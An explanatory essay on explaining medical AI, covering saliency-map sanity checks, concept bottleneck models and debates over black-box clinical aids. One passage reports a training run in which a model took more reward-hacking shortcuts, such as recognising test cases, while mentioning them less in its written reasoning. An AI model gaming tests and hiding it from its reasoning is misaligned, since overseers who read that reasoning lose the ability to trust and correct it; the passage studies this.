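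In a second test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels but could only guess on new images. When applied to these networks, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any model or training, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

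Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. The results also depend on the similarity measure. By one of the four, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as maps from the methods that failed.

Test results also depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any saliency map will highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that decided the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This evidence gave no reason to prefer either method.

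### Deleting, planting and intervening

A deletion test uses the ranking that a map gives to the parts of an image. The tester removes the highest-ranked parts first and records the output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. A common summary is the average drop over K steps, known as the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x with the top k parts removed)]

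Suppose a network gives a slide a 0.90 probability of tumour. Removing the four squares that one map ranks highest, one by one, lowers this to 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, an average drop of 0.625. Another map ranks the same squares in a different order, and the probability falls to 0.85, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.10, an average drop of 0.35. The first map was better at ranking the most influential squares first. An insertion test instead starts with a blurred image and reveals the highest-ranked parts.

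Deletion tests share the weaknesses of occlusion, including that they create unnatural images. And if a tumour fills the whole image, hiding one part of it changes the network's output little, even if the network was using that part.

A tester who plants a shortcut in the training data knows what a correct explanation should show. For example, a developer could print a small letter on every pneumonia X-ray in the training set, train a network, and confirm that removing the letter changes its output. A faithful map of that output should highlight the letter. The two-object pictures work similarly, because the researchers chose which object determined the label. But a method that finds the letter may still miss a shortcut with no particular location, such as a slight difference in brightness between scanners.

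The most direct test of an explanation is to change the claimed cause and see whether the model's output changes. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that Grad-CAM and similar tools are measuring instruments and do not provide an explanation. On this view, a person has to turn the map into a claim that could prove false, such as "the network relies on the side marker", which can then be tested by swapping the markers. However, an intervention can only test causes that somebody has thought of, and changing one part of an image may accidentally alter others.

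### Comparing maps with radiologists

Many medical studies instead compare maps with the areas that doctors mark. The best-known example is by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in its final form in October 2022. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions and devices on a set of chest X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined them again, to show how closely experts agree, and the team compared both sets with maps from seven saliency methods. One measure was the overlap between two regions:

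overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

The other measure was the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's brightest point lay inside the radiologists' outline. The team used only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the condition.

All seven methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but on average its overlap was 26.6 per cent lower than theirs and its hit rate 29.4 per cent lower. The gap was greatest for findings that were small or complex in shape. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2 per cent lower for lung lesions, but 56.1 per cent higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

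Harvard Medical School summarised the study under the title *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, which is a fair verdict on using the maps to locate disease. But agreement with radiologists measures whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether the model or the saliency method is at fault. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, scoring 0.969 where 1 is perfect, yet the overlap between the maps and the radiologists' outlines of these devices was only 0.163. The network may have recognised a device from a short piece of wire. A map that marked only that piece would be faithful but score badly against an outline of the whole device.

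### Disagreement between methods

*AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (Yesil Science, August 2026) reported that tools for explaining cancer diagnoses to pathologists "cannot agree on what matters most". The underlying study, *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026), applied several explanation methods to three networks that detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. It measured how much the explanations overlapped with pathologists' marks on up to 2,847 images, and used deletion to measure faithfulness.

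| Method | Overlap with pathologists' marks (most accurate network) | Average drop in the deletion test (all three networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, averaged over three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME with square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The methods rank in the same order in both tests, except for SHAP, which moves from third place to first. Grad-CAM++ came first in one test and a close second in the other, so the figures don't support Yesil Science's conclusion that developers can't have both qualities in a single tool.

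The methods also marked broadly similar regions. Costa da Silva compared them in pairs using the Dice coefficient, which is 0.5 for two regions of equal size that share half their area. The average scores for the pairs ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. A pathologist would therefore see the same general area marked with different edges, although these are averages and the methods may mark very different regions in some images.

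Costa da Silva reports no significant difference in overlap between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP, but the reported margins of error for the two averages are far apart. With so many images, a gap of 0.06 should have been easy to detect, so one of these results is probably wrong. The study used a single collection of images and did not ask pathologists to work with the maps. It proposes showing pathologists only the areas that at least two methods mark. This would remove some oddities of individual methods, but methods that share a weakness can agree and still be wrong.

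For whole slides, researchers often use attention maps, which show how much weight a network gives to each small piece of tissue. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) say that people widely use heat maps to check these models and look for new signs of disease, but that the maps' validity "has barely been investigated". They propose a general framework for evaluating the maps.

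### Written rationales

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes the explanations plausible but not necessarily true. MYCIN displayed the rules it was applying, whereas a language model generates its reasons word by word, as it does its answer, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that influenced the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, because the reasoning becomes part of the model's input, but it may still leave out something that had more influence.

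Testers can adapt the tests for heat maps to written explanations. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and cites a cloudy patch in the left lung. A tester can swap the side marker and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes but neither explanation mentions the marker, the model has left out a cause. If the model writes its reasoning before the diagnosis, the tester can also delete the mention of the patch and let the model continue. If the diagnosis stays the same, the patch may have affected it little, or the model may have drawn on the same evidence in the image.

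Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The penalty gave the model a reason to stop mentioning shortcuts as well as to stop taking them.

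Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent, but words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

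In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the same thing could happen to a medical model if its developers rewarded it for rationales that doctors liked.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

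Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Her case for doing this in high-stakes decisions has four main premises:

1. A single error can do serious harm, so the people responsible need to be able to check the reasoning behind each output.
2. A post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
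3. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the calculation that produced the output.
4. A team that makes the effort can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.

If all four are true, a black box with an added explanation brings extra risk and no benefit.

The first premise suits medicine well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts high-stakes decisions with the low-stakes tasks for which the field developed, such as handwriting recognition and online advertising.

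Rudin's claim about post hoc explanations is convincing when the explanation is a simplified copy of the model. If a small decision tree gives the same output as a network for 90 per cent of patients, it misdescribes the network for the other 10 per cent. But many explanations aren't meant to reproduce the whole model. For example, the statement that swapping a side marker raised the COVID-19 network's score is true, though incomplete. To reject explanations like this, Rudin has to argue that they leave out too much. They often do for a doctor deciding about one patient, but a developer may need only the side-marker result to find a fault.

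The faithfulness of an interpretable model is useful only if people understand the model's inputs. CheXNet's last step, for example, is a weighted sum of unnamed activations, which a doctor can't interpret.

Rudin supports the claim about accuracy by arguing that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, as McDermid and colleagues' two ventilator networks did. With so many models, she argues, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to find a simple model.

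### Additive models and the asthma patients

An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The sigmoid function then turns z into a probability. Each f can be a curve rather than the straight line of an ordinary weighted sum, so the risk can rise slowly with age up to 65 and quickly after that. A doctor can see from the graph of each curve exactly how much that feature, such as age, added to the patient's score.

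The most famous argument for such models comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model, with readable rules, had learned from the same records that asthma lowers the risk of death, when doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The researchers worried that the network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see, so they decided not to use it on patients. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and his colleagues later built an additive model for pneumonia and found the same effect in its asthma term.

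The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The models had correctly learned the risk for patients who receive the usual care, but a doctor deciding who needs intensive care wants to know the risk without it. If a hospital had used the predictions to send low-risk patients home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that made their risk low.

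Suppose a patient's score is −2 before asthma is counted, a risk of about 0.12. If asthma contributes −0.4, the score falls to −2.4 and the risk to about 0.08. A doctor who saw that negative contribution would question it at once. The explanation was useful because it was faithful to the model and implausible, and a more plausible one would have hidden the problem. But the researchers could not tell from the model alone why the asthma term was negative. They also needed to know how hospitals treated these patients.

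A developer can set the asthma term to zero without changing the others, which is impossible in an ordinary neural network. This removes the obvious error but doesn't make the predicted risk correct. The records may include too few asthma patients who went without prompt treatment to show what the term should be. Other inputs that often accompany asthma may also account for part of the same effect.

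Additive models also have difficulty when the effect of one input depends on another. In the earlier sepsis example, an additive model that gave the right risks for patients with one sign or neither would put the risk for a patient with both signs at 0.49 instead of 0.80. Developers can fix this by adding a term for the pair, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a person can still read as a small table or a coloured grid. A model with hundreds of such terms would be much harder to follow.

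### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models suit records in which each column means something to a doctor. A pixel doesn't, so a readable model for images first has to turn the pixels into concepts. A concept bottleneck model does this in two steps:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first network, g, estimates whether each concept is present in the image x, for example "irregular border" or "blue-grey patches" on a photograph of a skin lesion. The second part, f, predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) emphasises that a user can intervene on the concepts. If the model has missed a bone spur on an X-ray, a radiologist can set that concept to "present" and the model will recalculate its prediction.

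*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates. In joint training, both learn together, and the developer balances accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the diagnosis.

The last two methods allow leakage, in which the concept estimates carry information that does not belong to the concepts. The estimates are usually probabilities, so small differences between them can carry this extra information. For example, g might give "irregular border" a probability of 0.91 for lesions photographed in one clinic and 0.97 for those from another. Both values mean the border is irregular, but f can use the difference to tell the clinics apart, and a doctor who sees "irregular border: present"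 will not know this. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that classified a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Formally, Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The estimate Ĉᵢ of a concept leaks if it contains more information about the diagnosis Y than the true value Cᵢ does. Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the estimate of one contains more information about another than it should. Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so developers can easily overlook it.

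A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated two such scores for four kinds of model. One kind, ECBM, scored almost zero on both, but only because it bypassed the bottleneck and predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

Most researchers in the area want to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model can't reliably identify reptiles if its list omits "scales", unless information about scales gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore considers some leakage benign if the model stays accurate and its predictions improve when an expert corrects the concepts, and adds that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not.

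This is a good defence of using leaky models for prediction, but a weaker defence of using them to account for decisions. A model without leakage may give a poor diagnosis because its list of concepts is incomplete, but those concepts are still the whole input to the diagnosis. With a leaky model, a patient could learn every concept and its weight and still not know what decided the outcome.

### Taking the concepts from a black box

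The usual way to choose concepts is to ask experts or a language model for a list. The network may not be able to recognise these concepts, and they may not be enough to make the diagnosis. Some aren't visible, such as "warm to the touch", which a language model listed for skin lesions.

In March 2026, researchers from MIT and the Politecnico di Milano published a method that starts with what a black box has already learned. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, describe four steps:

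1. A sparse autoencoder separates a trained network's activations into features.
2. A commercial AI model, GPT-4.1, looks at ten images that strongly activate each feature and ten that don't, and gives the feature a name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks each named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
4. The team uses these labels to train a new layer that detects the concepts, then trains a weighted sum that predicts the answer from them.

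The third step is necessary because a feature's name is only a guess about what it does. The team therefore trains the new layer to detect the named concept instead of using the feature itself.

De Santis and colleagues restrict how many concepts contribute to a prediction, to limit leakage and keep explanations short. On average, five concepts account for at least 95 per cent of the total contribution, so some predictions use more than five. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* simplifies this to a limit of five concepts for each prediction.

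In one example, the model wrongly diagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. This confirms that the concept was responsible for the error, but not that it really detects such nests, because the layer that recognises concepts is still a black box, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge. The layer's agreement with GPT-4.1's labels, which may themselves be wrong, averaged about 81 per cent for skin lesions and 67 per cent for the worst tenth of the concepts, on a scale where 50 per cent is chance.

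One test for leakage is to replace a model's concepts with random words. If the model does just as well, its accuracy can't come from what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues found that an earlier method came close to black-box accuracy on bird species with random words, even when it used only one or two per prediction. That method had looked for each concept only in images of certain species, so the concept effectively became a label for the species. With the new method, real concepts clearly beat random words when about three to five contributed to a prediction, but the advantage disappeared at ten or more. Even when few contributed, random words did much better than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

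### How much accuracy is lost

De Santis and colleagues compared the percentage of images their models classified correctly with the percentage for the black boxes they started from.

| Task | Black box | New method, about five concepts | New method, average over limits of 5 to 30 | Best earlier method, about five concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.67 | 73.70 | 74.18 | 69.12 |
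| Seven types of skin lesion | 79.37 | 72.75 | 75.51 | 64.55 |
| 1,000 everyday categories | 76.15 | 72.18 | 73.64 | 62.20 |

The new method recovers much of the accuracy that earlier ones lost, but the black box is still more accurate in every comparison. With five concepts, the skin model makes about 66 more mistakes per thousand images than the black box. A readable explanation of a wrong diagnosis is of little use to a patient whose melanoma only the black box would have detected. Letting more concepts contribute narrows the gap, but makes the explanation longer and allows more leakage.

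These results count against the claim that interpretable models are always as accurate, at least for images and with current methods. The claim has better support when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. Rudin's three-rule model predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS, and Caruana's additive model was about as accurate as the complex tree-based models his team compared it with. A clinical score that uses age, blood pressure and laboratory results is therefore a much better candidate for an interpretable model than a system that reads scans.

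Even for images, the accuracy lost by using a concept model instead of a black box may differ between a benchmark and a hospital. If the training and test images share a shortcut, a black box can gain accuracy from it that disappears elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues' network lost accuracy this way in Spain. A concept model that excluded the shortcut would score lower on the benchmark but might do better in a new hospital. However, the black box may also use real signs of disease that nobody has named. Zafeiriou and colleagues' prostate grading network, for instance, relied partly on unnamed features.

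Comparing black-box and interpretable models on patients from other hospitals would show which explanation is right for a particular task. A developer who wants to use a black box can reasonably be expected to make that comparison, with a serious attempt at an interpretable model, before claiming that the extra accuracy justifies giving up a readable decision.

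## Whether a clinical decision aid must explain itself

Suppose a hospital has made that comparison, and the black box is more accurate than the best interpretable model its developers could build. Many doctors and ethicists would still object to using it without explanations. Their argument has four premises:

1. A clinician who uses a decision aid has to answer for the decision.
2. To answer for it, she has to judge whether the aid's output is right for this particular patient.
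3. She can't judge that without the system's reasons.
4. Existing methods can give her those reasons.

If the fourth premise is false and the others are true, hospitals shouldn't use black boxes for these decisions at all, which is Rudin's position. Anyone defending the use of an unexplained black box therefore has to reject one of the other premises.

### Who answers for the decision

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that doctors who make a wrong diagnosis must explain how they reached it, whether or not the patient could have followed their reasoning. An objection is that people can only answer for what they control and understand. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, cite an argument that clinicians who use a black box lack control over the decision and awareness of its consequences,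 so they can't be fully accountable for it.

Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which few of them could fully explain. They understand enough about the machine to be in control of it. This comparison is only partly convincing, because a scanner produces an image that a radiologist then interprets, while a network like CheXNet produces the interpretation.

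Bagave and colleagues prefer joint accountability, partly to stop organisations from scapegoating the last person to use the software. A developer might answer for the training data, a hospital for choosing and monitoring the product, and a doctor for applying it to a patient. Bagave and colleagues see explanations as one tool for sharing information among these parties, not a complete solution. Sharing accountability narrows the first premise but doesn't refute it, because the doctor is still accountable for the decision about the patient.

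### Judging the output for one patient

A doctor who overrules an accurate decision aid can do harm. Suppose the aid gives the right diagnosis for 90 patients in 100, and a doctor overrules it for 15 of the 100. If she corrects six of its ten errors but also overrules nine correct diagnoses, 87 patients end up with the right diagnosis, three fewer than if she had accepted every output. Overruling the aid only helps if more than half of her changes are corrections.

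Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, gives an example in which such a judgement is hardly necessary. In *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he considers a model that predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours. By then it is too late to treat the patient, and the doctor can only call the family. Shah says that, to make that call, the doctor only needs to know that nine of the last ten such predictions were right. Calling a family unnecessarily does limited harm, but a doctor would have much more reason to question the prediction if the hospital also used it to decide whether to continue treatment.

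Doctors can disagree about treatment even when an algorithm's output is correct. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent the infection. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups want to put safety first, and the data support either course. To choose, a doctor needs to know the likely benefits and harms and what the parents want, but doesn't need to know how the algorithm calculated the risk.

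The case for explanations therefore depends on the other part of the judgement, whether the output is correct for this patient. It is strongest when errors cause serious harm and the doctor has relevant information that the system lacks, as when a radiologist has a side view that CheXNet never received.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The best-known objection to requiring explanations from clinical decision aids is that medicine has never required them of drugs. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) discusses the philosopher Alex John London's version of this objection. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified these prescriptions. Shah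 says that doctors don't fully know how most of the 4,900 drugs they routinely prescribe work, but use them because randomised trials have shown a benefit. He thinks "judicious testing should be enough" for AI models too.

The analogy also gives a reason to distrust plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more than the tumour, because they believed that taking more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Many women had the operation before clinical trials disproved the theory. A hospital might make a similar mistake if it chose a less accurate system because its reasons sounded better. London calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

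One clinician interviewed for *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of software for diagnosing rare diseases, would trust an algorithm as readily as a new heart drug if a good randomised trial showed that it worked. Many others in the study wanted to know something about how the algorithms worked and rejected "blind faith" in their output.

Shah adds that people use "explanation" for three things: an engineer's account of how the model calculates, a causal account of why the input leads to the outcome, and whatever information makes someone willing to use the model. A standard formula for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke provides all three. It only multiplies and adds, high cholesterol and blood pressure help to cause the disease, and a doctor can respond by prescribing a drug that lowers cholesterol. Other models provide only some of these. One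 model for predicting deaths in hospital relied on visits from a priest. The model was accurate, but doctors might have stopped using it if they had learned how it made its predictions.

### The reliabilist defence

Durán and Jongsma give the drug analogy a basis in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most people, for example, are justified in believing what they see without knowing how the eye works. On their version, computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe a system's recommended dose of chemotherapy because the system is reliable. They name four signs of reliability:

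- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with real data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the main features of the model or only an accident of how its makers built it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

This standard demands more than a high test score. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a program that inferred criminality from faces would fail the standard however well it scored, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

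Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods don't solve the problem they address. If a doctor uses a second program to explain how a skin-cancer classifier works, she needs a reason to believe the second program, and if that is also opaque she is no better off. This is a good argument against trusting a heat map without testing the method that produced it. But researchers can test an explanation method by planting shortcuts or swapping parts of an image, without understanding every step of the method. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque classifier, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method.

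Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely clear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) observe in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the two say reliabilism does not require transparency, but elsewhere call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Durán and Jongsma do say plainly that being justified in believing something is not enough to justify acting on it. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a patient has cancer and still need further reasons to start chemotherapy.

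### Where an algorithm differs from a drug

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, but people decide how an algorithm works, so a company that sells an unexplained model has usually chosen to build it that way.

A model that never changes can become inaccurate when its patients change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so the algorithm correctly learns to treat unclear scans from that area as high-risk. Five years later the factory has closed. If, say, 40 per cent of unclear scans from the area used to mean a serious cancer and only 10 per cent now do, the algorithm will still assign a risk of 40 per cent, and some patients will have operations they don't need. Nobody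 notices, because removing a tumour that would never have caused harm looks like a successful treatment.

An explanation could help here, because a local doctor who saw that the address had raised the score would know that the factory had closed. But Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, so their example supports repeated testing at least as strongly as it supports explanations. Drugs can also stop working when circumstances change, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant, and health services deal with this by monitoring results.

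Atypical patients are a bigger problem for the analogy. A trial shows a treatment's average effect on its participants. A doctor whose patient is unlike them can often use other knowledge about the drug. If the kidneys remove it from the body, for example, she may lower the dose for someone with kidney failure, even if the trial excluded such patients. With a black box, she can reason only from its average accuracy. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that clinical trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and soon become outdated. They also reject the assumption that people in medicine are content with unexplained treatments. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because users need to understand how such a complex device can fail, and researchers continue to investigate how drugs work even when the drugs are known to be effective.

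The tests also measure different things. A trial of a heart drug typically counts deaths or heart attacks, while developers often test a diagnostic model by comparing its outputs with labels on stored records. Hatherley and colleagues argue that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better health, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with the output. Doctors may ignore an accurate system, especially if they have seen it make mistakes or can't understand it. A less accurate system that they understand could do patients more good than a more accurate one they don't use.

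Buijsman supports this with experiments outside medicine. In one, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they usually kept to their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, because they made less effort with the better one. These results show that a hospital has to test the doctor and the system together, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that importance scores and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in most studies. A few explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have worked better.

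None of this refutes a careful version of the drug analogy. Someone who takes the analogy seriously should want trials that measure what happens to patients, follow-up after release, and a label that limits each system to the uses its makers have tested. The asthma example from the pneumonia research fits this view, because the danger came from using accurate predictions for an untested purpose. Grote takes a similarly practical approach in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity matters insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or to combine its output with a clinician's judgement.

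### Consent and the right to contest

Some reasons for wanting an explanation would remain even if a system improved everyone's health. Véliz and colleagues argue that a black box's recommendation of chemotherapy may contain hidden judgements about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. If the patient and doctor can't examine these, the patient can't give properly informed consent.

Durán and Jongsma reply that opacity isn't the cause of this problem. A system that offers only one treatment leaves the patient no choice, however well it explains itself. They propose that it rank several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each, so that the doctor can discuss them with the patient. The doctor needs to be able to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. This is right but incomplete, because a ranking also contains a value judgement. A list ordered by expected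 survival will suit some patients and mislead others, so patients need to know what the developers told the system to maximise. Developers can disclose that once, in a sentence, without explaining any individual output.

Contesting a decision is harder without an explanation. According to Buijsman, a patient who knows what data a system used can correct a wrong entry or add a missing one. But a patient who accepts the data and disputes the conclusion needs to know how the system reached it. General information about a system's purpose, accuracy and biases lets people challenge its use as a whole, but not a mistake in their own case. Without an explanation, the system is also harder to correct, because its developers may not know why it failed.

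Shah accepts part of this. He thinks the law should require a causal explanation when an AI system automatically denies someone a loan, bail or a place on a health care programme. He doubts that ordinary clinical work needs the same requirement, since a doctor there rarely leaves the decision to the software. The disagreement is therefore about how independent the doctor is. If she accepts nearly every output, her patient is in much the same position as someone automatically refused a loan.

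### The "false hope" of explaining single cases

Even if a doctor needs the system's reasons, existing methods may not provide them. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that thorough validation protects patients better than explanations of individual outputs. Cinà and colleagues summarise the paper's view as follows: explanation methods can help researchers study how a model behaves in general, but users often can't tell whether an explanation for a single patient makes sense, so they fall back on intuition.

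A doctor who sees a cloudy patch of lung in the bright area of a heat map will probably assume, perhaps wrongly, that the network responded to it. If she sees nothing there, the map gives her little reason to change her mind. To decide whether to act on the output, she needs a justification for it more than an account of how the system reached it. Hatherley and colleagues say research on explanations has neglected justification.

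Validation can find faults that no single explanation would show. For example, a hospital could run the system on 2,000 of its own past patients and discover that it misses a third of pneumonia cases in people with scarred lungs, which doctors looking at maps one at a time might never notice. An explanation can also do harm by reassuring people. *Trust and accuracy*, an article from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports Ghassemi's concern that explainable AI seems more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

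Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument applies mainly to images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so nobody can tell whether the network recognised the same thing in the highlighted area as the doctor did. But the items in a patient's record have clear meanings, so if a method singles out blood glucose and body mass index, a clinician can consider whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction. She may also distrust the output because the system has treated a worrying laboratory result as unimportant. Doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, such as when a scan suggests an infection but blood tests don't.

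This is a good reply, but a clear label doesn't make the score beside it clear. The score for glucose still depends on the baseline and on how the method treats features that occur together. The reply is strongest for models that a clinician can read directly, which don't need a post hoc method.

Cinà and colleagues also deny that hospitals have to choose between validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive and most new drugs fail them, so it makes sense to use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. Clinicians can report odd explanations for individual patients, and developers can then look for a wider fault. These are good uses, but they help developers understand their models and don't show that a doctor can rely on an explanation when she decides what to do for one patient.

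Their reply about p-values, a common statistical measure, is less convincing. They say that many researchers misuse p-values, and that this is not a good argument for abandoning significance testing. But a statistician can show that someone has misused a p-value because it has an exact definition, whereas there is no agreed measure of whether a heat map is right.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a black box, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments with clinicians can test the claim about accuracy.

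### Using a black box without having to explain it

Buijsman proposes a way to use opaque systems even if the "false hope" argument is right. Doctors have to explain only their final decision, so the system should do some other part of the work.

One example is a system for suspected sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, rather than predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the software. Another example comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In the arrangement Buijsman describes, one radiologist and an AI system read it independently, and if either finds something suspicious, the woman goes for further tests, which determine the final diagnosis. This detected more cancers and saved a great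 deal of work.

Both designs avoid asking a doctor to approve or reject an output she can't evaluate, but the system still has influence. If only the software marks a woman's scan as suspicious, the tests will show whether she has cancer, but she can't learn what the software found. If the sepsis system never suggests the test that would have revealed a rare disease, the doctor may explain her diagnosis accurately and still leave out the reason it was wrong. Buijsman assumes that clinicians will remain able to decide for themselves which tests a patient needs.

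### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

Explanations also affect who has to pay when a patient comes to harm. Doctors are usually liable only if they were negligent, meaning they took less care than a conscientious doctor would have in the same situation. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being negligent. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that the division of responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnoses is still partly unresolved.

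Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, compare two imaginary systems. The "Oracle" gives a diagnosis and no reasons, while the "AI Colleague" justifies its diagnosis as well as another doctor could. With the Oracle, a doctor who agrees with a wrong diagnosis has a defence, because the system's agreement suggests that her mistake was not unreasonable, and she can blame the manufacturer for misleading her. If she disagrees and the system was right, she has no such defence. Let L be the cost of full liability and S the smaller share she bears if both are wrong:

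| Doctor's choice | Oracle is right | Oracle is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0 | S |
| Disagrees | L | 0 |

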